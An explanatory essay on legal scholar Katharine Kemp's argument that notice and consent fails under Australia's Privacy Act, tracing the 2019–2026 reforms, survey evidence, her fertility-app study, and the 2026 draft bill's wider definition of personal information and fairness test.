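# Katharine Kemp on reforming Australia's Privacy Act and the failure of notice and consent

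## The Privacy Act, its review and Kemp's part in the debate

Katharine Kemp, a legal scholar at UNSW Sydney, argues that Australia's federal privacy law lets companies justify unfair uses of personal data by pointing to consent that people never meaningfully gave. Kemp wants the law to cover more kinds of data and to require companies to act fairly and reasonably in substance, even when customers have consented. Kemp also wants the regulator to enforce the rules far more often.

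Kemp works on the overlap of data privacy, consumer protection and competition law, especially the misuse of market power. According to a UNSW profile published around 2023, Kemp co-leads the Data as a Source of Market Power research stream at the university's Allens Hub for Technology, Law & Innovation, and designed a data privacy law course that began in 2022. Kemp's argument reflects this background in competition law, attributing the failure of notice and consent more to unequal bargaining power than to careless reading. Kemp argues that even people who know a great deal about data protection cannot properly protect their own information, so the responsibility should not rest with individuals.

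### How the Act works

The Privacy Act 1988 (Cth) is a federal statute that at first dealt mainly with government agencies. In *Reflections on CyberCon 2026* and companion posts for the privacy consultancy IIS Partners, Shao (2026) counts three structural overhauls since it was passed. Parliament added credit reporting rules in 1990, extended the Act to the private sector in 2001, and in 2014 replaced two older sets of principles with the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs), which are still the core of the law.

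Whether those principles apply depends on two thresholds, the first of which concerns the organisation. The Act covers federal agencies and private organisations with an annual turnover above A$3 million. Most businesses at or below that line are exempt, and so are private employers' records about current and former staff. The Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response* (2023) recounts that when Parliament extended the Act to the private sector, small firms were thought to pose little risk to privacy and to face costs out of proportion to that risk. The Act still covers some small firms, including health service providers and businesses that trade in personal information without consent. Most Australians seem unaware of the exemptions, since a majority in a 2023 survey for the regulator thought that every type of organisation had to comply.

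The other threshold is that the Act applies only to personal information, currently defined as information or an opinion about an individual who is identified or "reasonably identifiable". The Act does not regulate what companies do with any other data. Kemp says many companies rely on this limit, arguing that their tracking and profiling involve no personal information.

Once data is inside, thirteen APPs govern it from collection to destruction. Consent matters in some of them and has no role in others.

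| Principle | What an organisation must do | Where consent comes in |
|---|---|---|
| APP 1 | Publish a clear privacy policy | No role |
| APP 3 | Collect only what its functions or activities reasonably require, by lawful and fair means | Required for sensitive information, such as health data, with exceptions |
| APP 5 | Take reasonable steps to tell people who is collecting their data, and why | No role; this is the notice rule |
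| APP 6 | Use or disclose data only for the purpose of collection | Permits a different purpose |
| APP 7 | Limit direct marketing and offer an opt-out | Generally required for sensitive information, and often for data from third parties |
| APP 8 | Take reasonable steps to see that overseas recipients respect the APPs | Can lift that duty, after an explicit warning |
| APP 11 | Keep data secure, and destroy or de-identify it when no longer needed | No role |
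| APPs 12 and 13 | Give people access to their data and correct errors | No role |

Suppose a hardware chain runs a loyalty scheme. It can record purchases without asking for consent because it needs the record to award points. If the chain then wants to sell the purchase histories to a data broker, APP 6 restricts the sale because it is a new purpose that few members would expect, but the chain can go ahead if members consent. The Act defines consent only as "express consent or implied consent", so the chain can put the sale in its terms and argue that members who kept scanning their cards agreed to it. Under the regulator's guidelines, consent should also be voluntary, informed, current and specific, but the guidelines are not part of the Act.

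Lawyers call that reasoning notice and consent. Under it, a company may use people's data because it told them what it would do, and the law treats them as having agreed. Shao traces the idea to *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), in which Alan Westin described privacy as something individuals manage for themselves once they have information and a choice. Westin's thinking influenced the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and most of the world's privacy laws derive from those guidelines.

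The label "notice and consent" only partly describes the Australian Act. An ordinary business can collect ordinary personal information without consent if it has a genuine reason, and the test of that reason is objective. *Digital Bytes* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Johnson Winter Slattery, summarises guidelines that the regulator updated this year. Under those guidelines, the test depends on the organisation's functions "in practical reality", not the functions it asserts, and it is not enough that the information would be helpful or convenient to have. Kemp's complaint is therefore strongest for APP 6, where consent permits uses that the purpose rule would otherwise block, and for sensitive information, where consent is the main safeguard on collection.

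The regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), writes guidelines, investigates complaints, opens its own inquiries, makes formal determinations and can ask the Federal Court to impose penalties. It also receives notices of serious data breaches, 1,205 of them in 2025. In a recent complaint, a former customer of American Express Australia alleged that an employee had looked into a former partner's financial records with no business reason. The OAIC found that the company had breached APP 11 by failing to take reasonable steps to secure its records. Among other things, the company had no uniform log of who opened which account and no rule against staff opening the accounts of friends and family. It had to apologise, install technical controls within six months and pay compensation, reportedly a little over A$20,000.

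Australians cannot go straight to court for damages over a breach of the Australian Privacy Principles and have to go through the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. A direct right of action has been one of the contested proposals in the reform debate. People can now sue over a serious invasion of privacy under a separate statutory tort that Parliament created in 2024.

### The reform sequence, 2019 to 2026

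The present round of reform began in 2019, when the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, finished its Digital Platforms Inquiry, a study of how search engines and social media were affecting the markets for news and advertising. The ACCC recommended major changes to privacy law, arguing that platforms had far more bargaining power and information than their users. Kemp starts from much the same premise.

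The Attorney-General's Department then formally reviewed the Act. It published an issues paper in October 2020 to identify problems and a discussion paper in October 2021 to test possible solutions. Before the department had finished, large cyberattacks hit the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank, and in late 2022 Parliament sharply raised the maximum penalties and gave the OAIC stronger powers. Kemp thought these changes alone would have limited effect, because the Act's weak rules still allowed most of what companies did with data.

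The department released its Privacy Act Review Report (the Review Report) in February 2023, and the government responded that September. Where the government "agreed" with a proposal, the department would draft legislation and consult on the wording. Where it "agreed in-principle", the department would first hold more talks with business and fully analyse the costs and benefits to decide whether and how to implement the proposal. The government agreed only in-principle to the proposals that matter most to Kemp's case: the wider definition of personal information, the fair and reasonable test and the removal of the small business exemption.

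The first tranche therefore came without them. The government introduced the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill on 12 September 2024. Parliament passed it on 29 November, and it received Royal Assent on 10 December, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Government Response to the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee Report* (2026). Among other changes, the resulting statute (the 2024 Act) gave the Privacy Act a new aim, to "recognise the public interest in protecting privacy" (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024). The 2024 Act did not follow the 2023 sorting exactly, because it included the statutory tort, which the government had promised only to explore.

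The second tranche took almost two more years. On 31 August 2026 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, released a consultation paper and a draft of the Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026 (the 2026 draft bill) (Attorney-General's portfolio, *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, 2026). The draft takes up the deferred definition and the fairness test, and goes further than the review had contemplated by replacing APPs 3, 4 and 6 outright. In *One giant leap* (2026), the law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls this a decisive shift from the government's measured response to the review and the modest changes of the first tranche.

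### How the proposal counts fit together

Counts of the Review Report's proposals differ because some cover all 116 and others cover only the 89 aimed at legislation. The government agreed or agreed in principle to 106 of the 116, as the lawyers Furse and Saunders (2024) report, and noted the other ten. Some of the 116 were only for guidance or further work. Of the 89 aimed at legislation, the government agreed to 25, agreed in principle to 56 and noted 8.

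The first bill, in September 2024, covered 23 of the 25 legislative proposals that the government had firmly accepted. The government could truthfully cite that figure and say that it supported more than nine in ten of all the proposals, even though about three quarters of the legislative ones were still outstanding.

The 2026 package brings a fresh set of numbers. The consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), speaks of "roughly 40 proposals", and its own breakdown adds up to 41:

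- 25 proposals from the review that strengthen privacy protection
- 5 from the review that clarify or simplify obligations
- 4 new measures to simplify obligations further
- 7 new measures to make the OAIC more efficient

The 25 proposals in this list are not the same 25 that the government accepted in 2023, nearly all of which were already in the first bill. If no proposal appears in both tranches, together they cover a little over fifty of the review's 116 proposals.

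### Where the draft bill stands

The draft bill is not law and may still change. The Attorney-General's Department's consultation page, *Privacy Reform* (2026), says it "remains subject to further consideration by government". Comments closed on 18 September 2026, eighteen days after the bill's release. Gilbert + Tobin describe submissions as capped at 1,000 words, but the consultation page only encouraged people to keep to about that length. Either way, that left little room to discuss a rewrite of the core principles, though the department could also draw on about 900 written submissions from earlier stages.

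The government has said that it intends to introduce the bill before the end of 2026, according to *A new era for privacy* (2026), a briefing from Allens, the law firm the UNSW hub is named after. *A further stage of privacy reform* (2026), a note from another firm, Thomsons, gives a more ambitious aim of having the reforms legislated by December. That looks optimistic, because Johnson Winter Slattery's October bulletin and the IIS Partners posts still deal with an exposure draft, and no news report of the bill's introduction had come to light by early December. Parliament's list of bills would confirm whether the government has met its deadline.

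### Kemp's research and articles

UNSW says that the review, the Digital Platforms Inquiry and a later ACCC inquiry into digital platform services all cited Kemp's research extensively. It also says they did so "influentially", but influence is harder to show, and a university's promotional profile of its own researcher is weak evidence for it. The Allens Hub's March 2023 submission on the Review Report sometimes causes confusion, but other scholars signed it, and its positions should not be credited to Kemp.

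The longer studies mostly examine what companies tell people about their data. In 2022 Kemp presented a report to the ACCC's National Consumer Congress on misleading claims that data is anonymous. Kemp's study of the privacy terms of popular fertility apps followed in March 2023, with a consumer guide produced with Choice, the consumer group. Kemp has also studied "data enrichment", in which a company supplements its customer data with information it buys from or exchanges with others. Work with the non-profit Consumer Policy Research Centre has examined how well people understand privacy terms.

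Kemp's shorter articles for general readers follow the reform closely. The Australian Privacy Foundation, an advocacy group, lists ten. The main ones, in the order of the events they discuss, are these:

- *The ACCC is suing Google for misleading millions*, on a pop-up notice about wider tracking, and on why winning such a case would not fix the practice.
- *ACCC 'world first'*, on the Federal Court's finding that Google misled some Android users about location data in 2017 and 2018.
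- *How one simple rule change could curb online retailers' snooping on you*, for which Kemp read 26,000 words of privacy terms from eBay and Amazon and compared them with those of local rivals. None set a standard worth commending.
- *A new proposed privacy code promises tough rules and $10 million penalties for tech giants*, on a plan for a code to bind online platforms. The article predicts that companies will drag out the drafting and dispute the meaning of personal information.
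- *This law makes it illegal for companies to collect third-party data to profile you*, on a rule already in the Act that companies ignore and the regulator has almost never enforced.
- *Proposed privacy reforms could help Australia play catch-up with other nations*, on the Review Report.
- *Popular fertility apps are engaging in widespread misuse of data*, a summary of the 2023 study.
- *70% of Australians don't feel in control of their data*, on the research with the Consumer Policy Research Centre.

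The article on the Review Report shows most directly where Kemp and the department disagree. Kemp welcomes many of the proposals as a start on catching up with the leading privacy laws abroad, but is much more critical of the approach to targeted advertising, arguing that the department largely accepted the existing business model and left the imbalance of power between companies and consumers in place.

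## Why Kemp says notice and consent does not protect people

Kemp was already complaining about the balance of power in May 2018, arguing in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, that ignoring privacy policies is often rational (Kemp 2018). Researchers had just found that 94% of Australians did not read every policy that applied to them, and some people took this as a sign that Australians do not care about privacy. Kemp gave four reasons why someone who cares a great deal would still not read the policies, and in each case the law makes matters worse.

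### Four reasons not to read

People do not have time to read privacy policies, because there are many of them, they are long, and companies keep changing them. Yet a company can treat continued use of its website as implied consent if the site links to its policy, so a visitor who never opens the link has supposedly agreed to the policy.

People who open a privacy policy often cannot understand it. Companies tend to start with assurances about how much they care, and only later reserve the right to use data for vague purposes such as "research, marketing, for efficiency purposes". The law lets them bundle those purposes into one consent, so they never have to explain any of them separately.

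Even a customer who fully understands a privacy policy cannot negotiate its terms. An online shop needs a name and address to deliver a parcel. It does not need to pass the customer's details to "business partners" for marketing research, but it can bundle the two uses, so the customer has to accept both or buy nothing.

Sometimes people also cannot avoid a service or its terms. Schools pick the apps that parents must use, many jobs require a social media account, and rival companies often have much the same terms. If using a service counts as consent, people who have to use it cannot refuse consent.

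The last two reasons would hold even if every policy fitted on one page, because reading terms is of little use to people who cannot change or refuse them. Shorter, plainer notices would therefore fix only half of the problem. A ban on bundling would do more, because a parent could then use the school's app and refuse the extras, but only if the company described them honestly.

### How long reading would take

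Kemp says people would need 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks, to read the privacy policies of the websites they visit. The figure comes from McDonald and Cranor's 2008 American study, *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They estimated that the average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year.

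1,462 policies × 10 minutes = 14,620 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year ≈ 40 minutes a day

Americans spent about 72 minutes a day online at the time, so reading the policies would have taken more than half that long.

The number of sites is the least certain input. The ratings firm Nielsen had weekly and monthly counts but no annual one, so McDonald and Cranor multiplied the monthly count by twelve and reduced the result to account for repeat visits. Their estimates range from 181 to 304 hours a year. Their closing discussion gives 201 hours without explanation, but their inputs multiply to 244. They also estimated that skimming each policy for the answer to a single question would take 154 hours. They conceded that people may not need to read everything. For example, someone who worries only about credit card theft can skip the policy of a site that takes no cards. Doing everything that notice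 and consent expects would therefore take 244 hours, which is more than sensible caution would require. Kemp's argument holds even if the true figure is much lower, because a tenth of that time is still three working days a year.

Policies have probably grown longer since then. CHOICE's *Who has 14 hours to read privacy policies?* (2024) reports on a small exercise by the Consumer Policy Research Centre, in which eight Australians and one European logged the privacy policies and settings they encountered in 24 hours. The policies averaged 13,323 words, or about 56 minutes each, and a day's worth would have taken 14 hours to read. Microsoft's was more than 90,000 words long. Changing the available privacy settings would have taken the Australians another half hour a day, and 37% of the sites and apps had no such settings.

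Multiplying those 14 hours by 365 would overstate the yearly total, since most people return to the same sites the next day. Eight people are also far too few for a national estimate. But if the newer average length is close to typical, the old site count would give about 1,360 hours a year instead of 244.

### What people tell researchers

The 94% figure comes from a survey that the Consumer Policy Research Centre commissioned from the pollster Roy Morgan. According to Roy Morgan Research's *Consumer Understanding of Consent to Data Collection, Usage and Sharing* (2018), adults answered a nine-minute online questionnaire in late February and early March 2018, after focus groups helped shape the questions. The Centre's *Consumer Data and the Digital Economy* (2018) reports a nationally representative sample of 1,004 people but dates the survey to March and April.

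The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes people who read nine policies out of ten. Kemp's argument gets more support from the over two-thirds of Australians who said they had agreed to terms they were not comfortable with, most often because there was no other way to get the product or service. 91% thought that companies should collect only what they need to provide the service. 95% wanted to be able to opt out of some collection, use or sharing, though Kemp went on to ask for much stronger protection than an opt-out.

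*Singled Out* (Kemp, Gupta and Campbell, 2024) examines what people understand, using a survey of 1,000 Australians that the trade publication Mi3 dates to September 2023. In a companion article, *Why Australia's data privacy laws are in real need of reform* (2024), Kemp reports that more than 70% of respondents felt they had very little or no control over what online businesses share with other companies. Most did not understand terms such as "advertising ID", a code usually assigned to a phone or other device, or "hashed email address". Hashing turns an address into a string of characters. The same address gives the same string each time, so two companies that use the same method can match their records on a customer without exchanging the address. Most respondents either did not know that such data could single them out or thought it unlikely.

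The best evidence on the current situation is the regulator's survey. The OAIC (2026) surveyed 1,504 adults and compared their answers with those of the 1,916 people in its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023* (2023).

| Share of adults who agree that | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| They are in control of their data privacy | 32% | 20% |
| They can use settings to control how most services use their data | 39% | 24% |
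| Most organisations are transparent about how they use personal information | 42% | 24% |
| They have no choice but to accept data practices to get services | 50% | 58% |
| Protecting their privacy is too much effort | 28% | 39% |
| It is fair to share some data to use services | 55% | 47% |

In the 2026 survey, 69% said that over the past year they had always or often agreed to a policy without reading most or all of it. This group was as likely as everyone else (87%) to have become more concerned about privacy over five years, which suggests that people who skip policies still care about privacy. They were also more likely than people who read policies to feel that consent is rarely or never a real choice (73% to 56%).

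But the same people were less likely to put data security among their top three considerations when choosing a product (28% compared with 44%). Across the whole sample, 63% included quality in their top three, 54% included price, and 25% included collecting as little data as possible. If they have to see advertising, 47% would prefer it to be targeted.

Stated preferences are often unreliable because people can agree that companies should collect only what they need without giving anything up. The 91% might be lower if the question mentioned a monthly fee. The survey cannot show how much people would pay for privacy, or what the law should forbid. Behaviour is not a much better guide, because clicking "I agree" reveals a preference only if people know what they are agreeing to, and the comprehension questions suggest that most do not. Those questions are the strongest part of the survey evidence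 because they have right and wrong answers. People's feeling that they have no control is weaker evidence, and we can only tell whether it is justified by looking at what companies do.

### Concealed data practices

*Concealed Data Practices and Competition Law* (Kemp, 2019) offers an explanation for why people understand so little. A supplier engages in "concealed data practices" when its terms give weak privacy protection and it hides how far those terms go, what it does under them, or the possible consequences for customers. The definition requires both weak terms and concealment, so it excludes a company that openly admits to selling all the data it holds, and one whose policy is unreadable but whose data practices are harmless.

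Kemp says privacy policies hide their worrying terms. They open with a promise and a few uses of data that nobody would mind, then put the worrying terms much later, in permissive language ("we may disclose"), alongside examples of beneficial uses. Many companies also reserve the right to change the terms and leave customers to check the website for updates. Kemp points out that nobody would let a snack manufacturer present nutritional information this way.

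Privacy policies seem to reassure people. In the 2018 Roy Morgan survey, almost one in five Australians thought that if a company had a privacy policy, it would not share their data with others. ACCC research from the same year, which Kemp cites, put the figure at 36%. Monash University's *First national study reveals 'fractured awareness' of Australians' digital privacy* puts it above two-thirds, based on a 2026 study of only 239 people. The samples and questions differ too much to show a trend, but the mistake is clearly common.

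Companies have an obvious motive to conceal how they use data. A fitness tracker would be harder to sell if buyers knew that its data could raise their health insurance premiums. Concealment also weakens competition, since a company that treats data well wins few customers if they cannot tell it apart from one that does not. For this reason Kemp sees the collection and use of data as a cost that companies impose on their customers, and rejects the common idea that people "pay" for free services with their data. If data were a price, the answer might be to get people a better deal. Kemp instead thinks that competition regulators should count its collection and use as a loss of quality.

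Kemp finds it hard to believe that the wording is accidental. That is an inference, and lawyers who draft broadly to avoid liability could produce much the same document without meaning to deceive, though it would leave customers just as poorly informed.

### The fertility apps

In *Your Body Our Data*, Kemp (2023) looked for such practices in fertility apps, which handle highly sensitive data, and chose twelve of the most popular in Australia by downloads and active use. Between January and March 2023, Kemp read the apps' privacy policies and the privacy messages on their websites, and went through the screens and settings of both the iPhone and Android versions.

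Five of the twelve apps told users that they do not sell data, but four of those five reserved the right, further down in their policies, to transfer it as a business asset. Flo's opening screens promised that a user's data "will never be sold", while its policy said that users' information would usually be among the assets transferred in a merger or sale of assets. My Calendar made a similar promise and had a similar term. Such clauses are routine in company policies, and one of the four apps, Period Calendar, offered users notice or a choice before a sale. Still, few people would expect "never" to exclude a sale of the business. Such sales do happen, as when the diagnostics group Labcorp bought the company behind the Ovia app.

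Pregnancy+, an app from Philips, asked new users to choose between "Gold" and "Silver" membership. In January 2023 the two descriptions were identical apart from the name and the number of stars. Philips disclosed the difference more than 1,100 words into a 5,500-word privacy notice. Gold members also let the app use their advertising ID so that Philips could target them on Facebook, Google and Pinterest. By late March Philips had added that Silver members might see irrelevant advertisements, but the descriptions still did not explain the tracking.

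Ovia's choice screen was no clearer. Ovia told users, in ordinary type, that its "advertising partners" might use data about their health, fertility and pregnancy. In the next sentence, in bold, it told them that it does not share with advertisers the health information they enter. Kemp could not work out how both were true, and the link that should have explained "advertising partners" led to a blank screen.

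Six apps used people's data for research by default, and five of them offered no way to opt out. Only Natural Cycles left the box unticked for users to decide. None of the apps that used data for research promised review by an ethics committee.

Kemp used the companies' written terms to infer their conduct, and did not audit the companies or analyse the data leaving the phones. The study is therefore good evidence of what companies told users and what rights they reserved, but weaker evidence of what they did. A company may never use a right it has reserved, or it may do worse than its terms allow, as the US Federal Trade Commission alleged of Flo in a case settled in 2021.

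### Whether people can simply refuse

The Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, argued in a 2017 report on data that people can decline a whole class of service, such as social media, "without adversely affecting their quality of life", even where a few firms dominate it. If that is right, Kemp's fourth reason fails and her third is weaker, because a customer who can leave has some bargaining power.

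In 2018, Kemp replied by pointing to the school apps and the jobs that require a social media account. Kemp later made the same point about renting a home, getting an insurance quote and shopping online in *Worried your address, birth date or health data is being sold?* These are good answers for services that people need, but not for optional ones such as period trackers. Kemp's own study mentions a period tracker, Euki, that shares no personal information with any other organisation. For optional services, the case has to rest on concealment, because people can leave but do not know they have a reason to.

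Some competition scholars go further than the commission. Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry, whom Kemp quotes, argue that people can generally assess the risks of disclosure, and that weaker privacy harms only a small group who care about it but have not used the tools available. The surveys are strong evidence against the first claim. Others argue that broad data use pays for free services. Kemp replies that privacy terms seldom seem limited to what is needed to fund the service, and more often give companies an open-ended licence. She may be right, but the wording of a policy cannot show how much revenue a company would lose under a narrower one.

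### From better consent to fairness

In 2018 Kemp wanted to repair consent by making it explicit, unbundled and revocable, broadly on the model of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and called this "an important first step". By 2024 Kemp was asking for a "fair and reasonable" test instead of take-it-or-leave-it consents. Kemp also rejected consumer education as a solution, because the terms have no fixed meaning, consumers should not bear the burden, and knowledge is useless to people who have no real choices.

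The fertility apps help explain the change. Pregnancy+ asked users for an active choice, separate from the rest of its terms, which is partly what Kemp had wanted in 2018. This did not protect users, because the company that wanted the data also designed the question. But in the 2023 study, Kemp still calls for "clear, active and unbundled consent" before an app passes intimate data to another organisation.

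Parliament did not change the definition of consent in 2024. The Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* would replace that definition and partly meet Kemp's original requests.

| What Kemp asked for in 2018 | Definition in the present Act | Consent clause in the 2026 draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit: people must take some action, and mere use of a service is not enough | Consent may be express or implied | Consent may still be express or implied, but must be unambiguous |
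| Unbundled: people can accept essential uses and refuse the rest | No requirement | Consent must be voluntary and specific, but there is no express ban on bundling |
| Revocable: people can withdraw consent to future uses at any time | No requirement | Consent must be current, but there is no express right to withdraw |

The draft's wording is close to the European standard that Kemp quoted in 2018, but the GDPR also requires "a clear affirmative act". Without those words, a company could still argue that customers consented by carrying on as before. The hardware chain that wants to sell its members' purchase histories would find it much harder to argue that scanning a loyalty card is specific and unambiguous consent, but the draft does not rule that argument out.

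Consent would also remain important. Under the new APP 4, organisations would generally need it to collect sensitive information and to trade personal information, which means disclosing it for money or other consideration, or for direct marketing. They would not need consent to collect sensitive information that is strictly necessary to provide a service the person has requested. A period tracker could probably rely on this exception to record cycle dates, but never to collect data for direct marketing.

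The consent rule would not cover some of the practices Kemp found in the apps. Transferring data in a business takeover would not count as trading unless payment for the data was a substantial purpose of the deal, so the gap between apps' promises to "never sell" data and their fine print would largely remain. The rule would better address Kemp's concerns about research, because consent could be less specific only where the project had gone through recognised ethics review.

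The draft relies on an opt-out for direct marketing. Companies would have to give people a simple way to refuse marketing messages, and a service funded by advertising could offer different terms to those who refuse, as long as they had a genuine choice to keep using it. Kemp had already objected to opt-outs in 2023, because companies design the screens and most people stick with the default. She also objected that when people opt out of seeing targeted advertising, companies may still track and analyse their activity for it. The draft's marketing rule covers only the messages, so any limit on the tracking behind them would have to come mainly from the fairness test.

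## What would replace reliance on consent: a wider definition and a fairness test

The fairness test that Kemp wants can restrain online tracking only if the Privacy Act covers the data that companies use to track people. It therefore depends on the wider definition of personal information.

### "About" and "relates to"

The Act currently covers information "about" an individual who is identified or reasonably identifiable. The word "about" became important in a dispute that began in 2013, when the journalist Ben Grubb asked the telecommunications company Telstra for the metadata it held on his mobile service. Telstra gave him billing records but withheld much of its network data, including IP addresses. The Privacy Commissioner ruled that Telstra had to hand over the data because it could match the records to him. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned that ruling, finding that the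 data was about the service Telstra provided and not about Grubb.

In *Privacy Commissioner v Telstra* (2017), the Full Federal Court dismissed the Commissioner's appeal. It held that information is not personal merely because it can be connected to a person. The person must also be a subject of the information, though one record can have several subjects. The appeal concerned only the meaning of "about", not whether the tribunal had applied it correctly to Grubb's data. The court therefore did not decide whether metadata is personal information, although people sometimes cite the case as deciding that it is not.

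The 2026 draft bill would replace "about" with "relates to". The Attorney-General's Department explains in its consultation paper that information can relate to a person who is not its main subject, and that the connection can come from how someone uses the information. For example, a building inspector's findings on storm damage relate to the property, but they also relate to the inspector if a regulator later uses them to investigate the inspector for negligence.

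On that reading, a log of the cell towers a phone has used would probably relate to the phone's owner, because it shows where the owner has been. Parliament already treats phone metadata that telecommunications companies must keep as personal information under a separate provision. The new wording would matter more for other data, such as the online identifiers, location data and inferences about behaviour that the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth mentions in *Australia's Privacy Act reforms*. A remote or trivial connection to a person would still not be enough, so disputes over borderline cases would continue.

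### Tracking people without their names

Information that relates to a person still falls outside the Act if nobody can reasonably identify that person. Some companies rely on this by tracking customers with a code instead of a name. Kemp and colleagues give the example of Quantium, a data business in the Woolworths supermarket group. They reconstruct its process from its privacy policy:

1. Quantium's clients remove their customers' names and attach a code to each customer, probably a hashed email address.
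2. Different clients use the same code for the same person, so Quantium can combine their records.
3. Quantium infers the person's behaviour, interests and preferences, and gives clients scores based on those inferences.
4. The clients know who their customers are, so they can act on the scores.

Quantium says it receives the data in de-identified form, and it told the ACCC that it is not a data broker. Kemp and colleagues think Quantium is almost certainly arguing that its contracts prevent it from identifying the people in the data. Such contracts may make a leak less harmful, but they do not help a customer whom one of Quantium's clients treats differently because of a score.

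Companies disagree on how to classify this kind of data. The credit bureau Equifax cited data linked to a cookie or mobile advertising ID as an example of data that is not personal information. Oracle's advertising policy listed cookie IDs, device identifiers and hashed email addresses as personal information that may indirectly identify someone.

Kemp argues that information should count as personal if it can be used to single a person out. In The Conversation's *70% of Australians don't feel in control of their data*, Kemp lists things a company can do with a profile, such as charging someone a higher price, hiding better offers or giving them lower priority in customer service. A company needs to recognise the same person again to do these things, but it does not always need their name.

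The draft bill largely adopts this position. Under a note to the new definition from the Attorney-General's Department, people can be identifiable without a name if information allows them to be "recognised, singled out, or otherwise dealt with as a distinct individual in practice". The note's examples include a pseudonym, location data and patterns of activity.

Companies could still argue that someone they single out is not identifiable, because the note says only that singling out "can" make a person identifiable, and the consultation paper counts controls on re-identification as relevant. A business like Quantium could say that its contracts are such controls. The note makes that argument much weaker, since the code already separates one shopper from all the others. Parliament could remove the doubt by putting singling out in the definition itself.

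Crompton and Shao (2026), of IIS Partners, consider the new definition a clarification, because the Act has never been limited to data with a name attached. Kemp and colleagues also think much coded data is already personal information. If they are right, the change is less radical than it looks, but it would still be useful, because companies have been able to act on the opposite view while the question was unsettled.

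### What the fairness test asks

Under the draft's new APP 3, an organisation may collect, use or disclose personal information only if doing so is lawful and "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". The Review Report had proposed much the same rule, which *Inching forwards*, by the law firm King & Wood Mallesons, describes as a cornerstone of the proposed reforms. The draft's version differs from the Review Report's in what an organisation has to weigh.

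| Matter | Review Report, 2023 | Draft bill, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations | Whether an individual would reasonably expect the handling | "whether a reasonable person would expect" it |
| Link to the organisation's work | Whether a company reasonably needs it for its functions or activities | Whether it "relates to one or more" of the organisation's functions or activities |
| Amount of data | The kind, sensitivity and amount | Whether "less information", or information that is not personal, would meet the purpose |
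| Openness | Not listed | Whether the organisation is "transparent about the means and the purposes" |
| Choice | Not listed | Whether the person has "genuine choice" |
| Harm | The risk of unjustified harm, and whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit | The "impact on the privacy of the individual" and "any risk of harm", including whether they are proportionate to the benefits |
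| Children | Whether the handling is in the child's best interests | The child's best interests "as a primary consideration" |
| Aims of the Act | Listed | Not listed |

The draft is firmer in one way, because organisations "must" consider its seven factors, while the review listed matters they "may" take into account. It is looser about purpose, because the factor is only whether the handling relates to what the company does, not whether the company reasonably needs the data, as in the review. The draft also brings back notice and consent as two of the factors, transparency and choice.

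Consent cannot override the fairness test, because the draft has no exception for consent. The exceptions cover handling that a law or court order requires or authorises, and listed situations such as serious threats to safety, suspected fraud and some health uses. Official identifiers, such as Medicare numbers, have their own rules. Where the new APP 4 requires consent, for sensitive information or for trading data, an organisation must obtain it and also pass the test.

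No single factor is decisive, and an organisation need not satisfy all seven. According to the consultation paper, people do not come to expect a practice simply because a privacy policy describes it, and a take-it-or-leave-it offer is not a genuine choice. It also says handling is unlikely to be proportionate if it puts people at significant risk mainly for the organisation's benefit. These explanations favour Kemp's position, but they are not in the bill, so their effect will depend on how far the regulator and the courts adopt them.

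The draft would replace APPs 3 and 6 and the current APP 4, which covers unsolicited information. It would also rewrite the notice rule in APP 5 and the marketing rule in APP 7.

### An illustration: a renter's email address

An invented case shows how the two reforms would work together. A renter applies for a flat through a rental platform. The platform hashes her email address and sells the hash to a data broker, which already holds a shopping profile under the same hash. The broker matches the two, infers her income from her purchases, and sells the estimate to other companies.

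Under the current law, the platform would struggle to deny that it was disclosing personal information, because it knows who she is. APP 6 would probably require her consent, since few renters would expect the sale. The platform would point to a clause in its privacy policy and say she agreed by applying.

The broker would argue that a hash is not personal information. If that argument failed, it would have to deal with APP 3, which requires organisations to collect data directly from the person unless that is unreasonable or impracticable. The Act has no express rule on whether working out her income counts as collecting it.

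Under the draft, the Act would almost certainly cover the hash and the profile, because the broker uses them to deal with her as a distinct person. Selling the hash would be a trade, so the platform would need her consent. A clause in its policy would probably not be enough, because the consultation paper treats bundled consent as unlikely to be voluntary.

Even if the platform asks her clearly and separately and she agrees, it still has to pass the fairness test. Transparency and choice would count in its favour. But housing is essential, the platform can process her application without selling anything, and the benefit goes mostly to the two companies. The platform could fail the test despite her consent, though the draft does not guarantee that result.

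The broker would have to pass the test separately. Trading in profiles is its business, so the factor about an organisation's functions would help it, but most of the other factors would count against it.

The draft would also make clear that the broker collects new personal information when it records the income estimate, whether an analyst or an AI model produced it. Collecting personal information would include "deriving it from other information", and the consultation paper mentions artificial intelligence. The broker would have to take any reasonable steps to notify her, but it may be unable to reach her if it holds only a hash.

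Inferring a person's health condition or religion would generally require consent, but inferring their income would not, because income is not on the draft's list of sensitive information. In the department's example, a company that records an order for a halal meal has not collected information about the customer's religion. If it later infers her religion to send her marketing for a religious festival, it has collected that information. This would be so even if the company never wrote the inference down, because using the inference would also count as collecting it.

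The platform might avoid the trading rule by having the broker only score applicants, on the platform's instructions. The broker would then be a "processor", and giving it the data would not be a trade. The renter would have to rely on the fairness test.

### Targeted advertising

In The Conversation in February 2023, Kemp argued that the Review Report left targeted advertising largely intact, partly because it proposed an opt-out. The ACCC and the UK's competition regulator had recommended an opt-in, under which companies could use personal data for such advertising only if people chose it. Kemp added that the tracking that continues after an opt-out can help create "lookalike audiences", groups of other people with similar traits.

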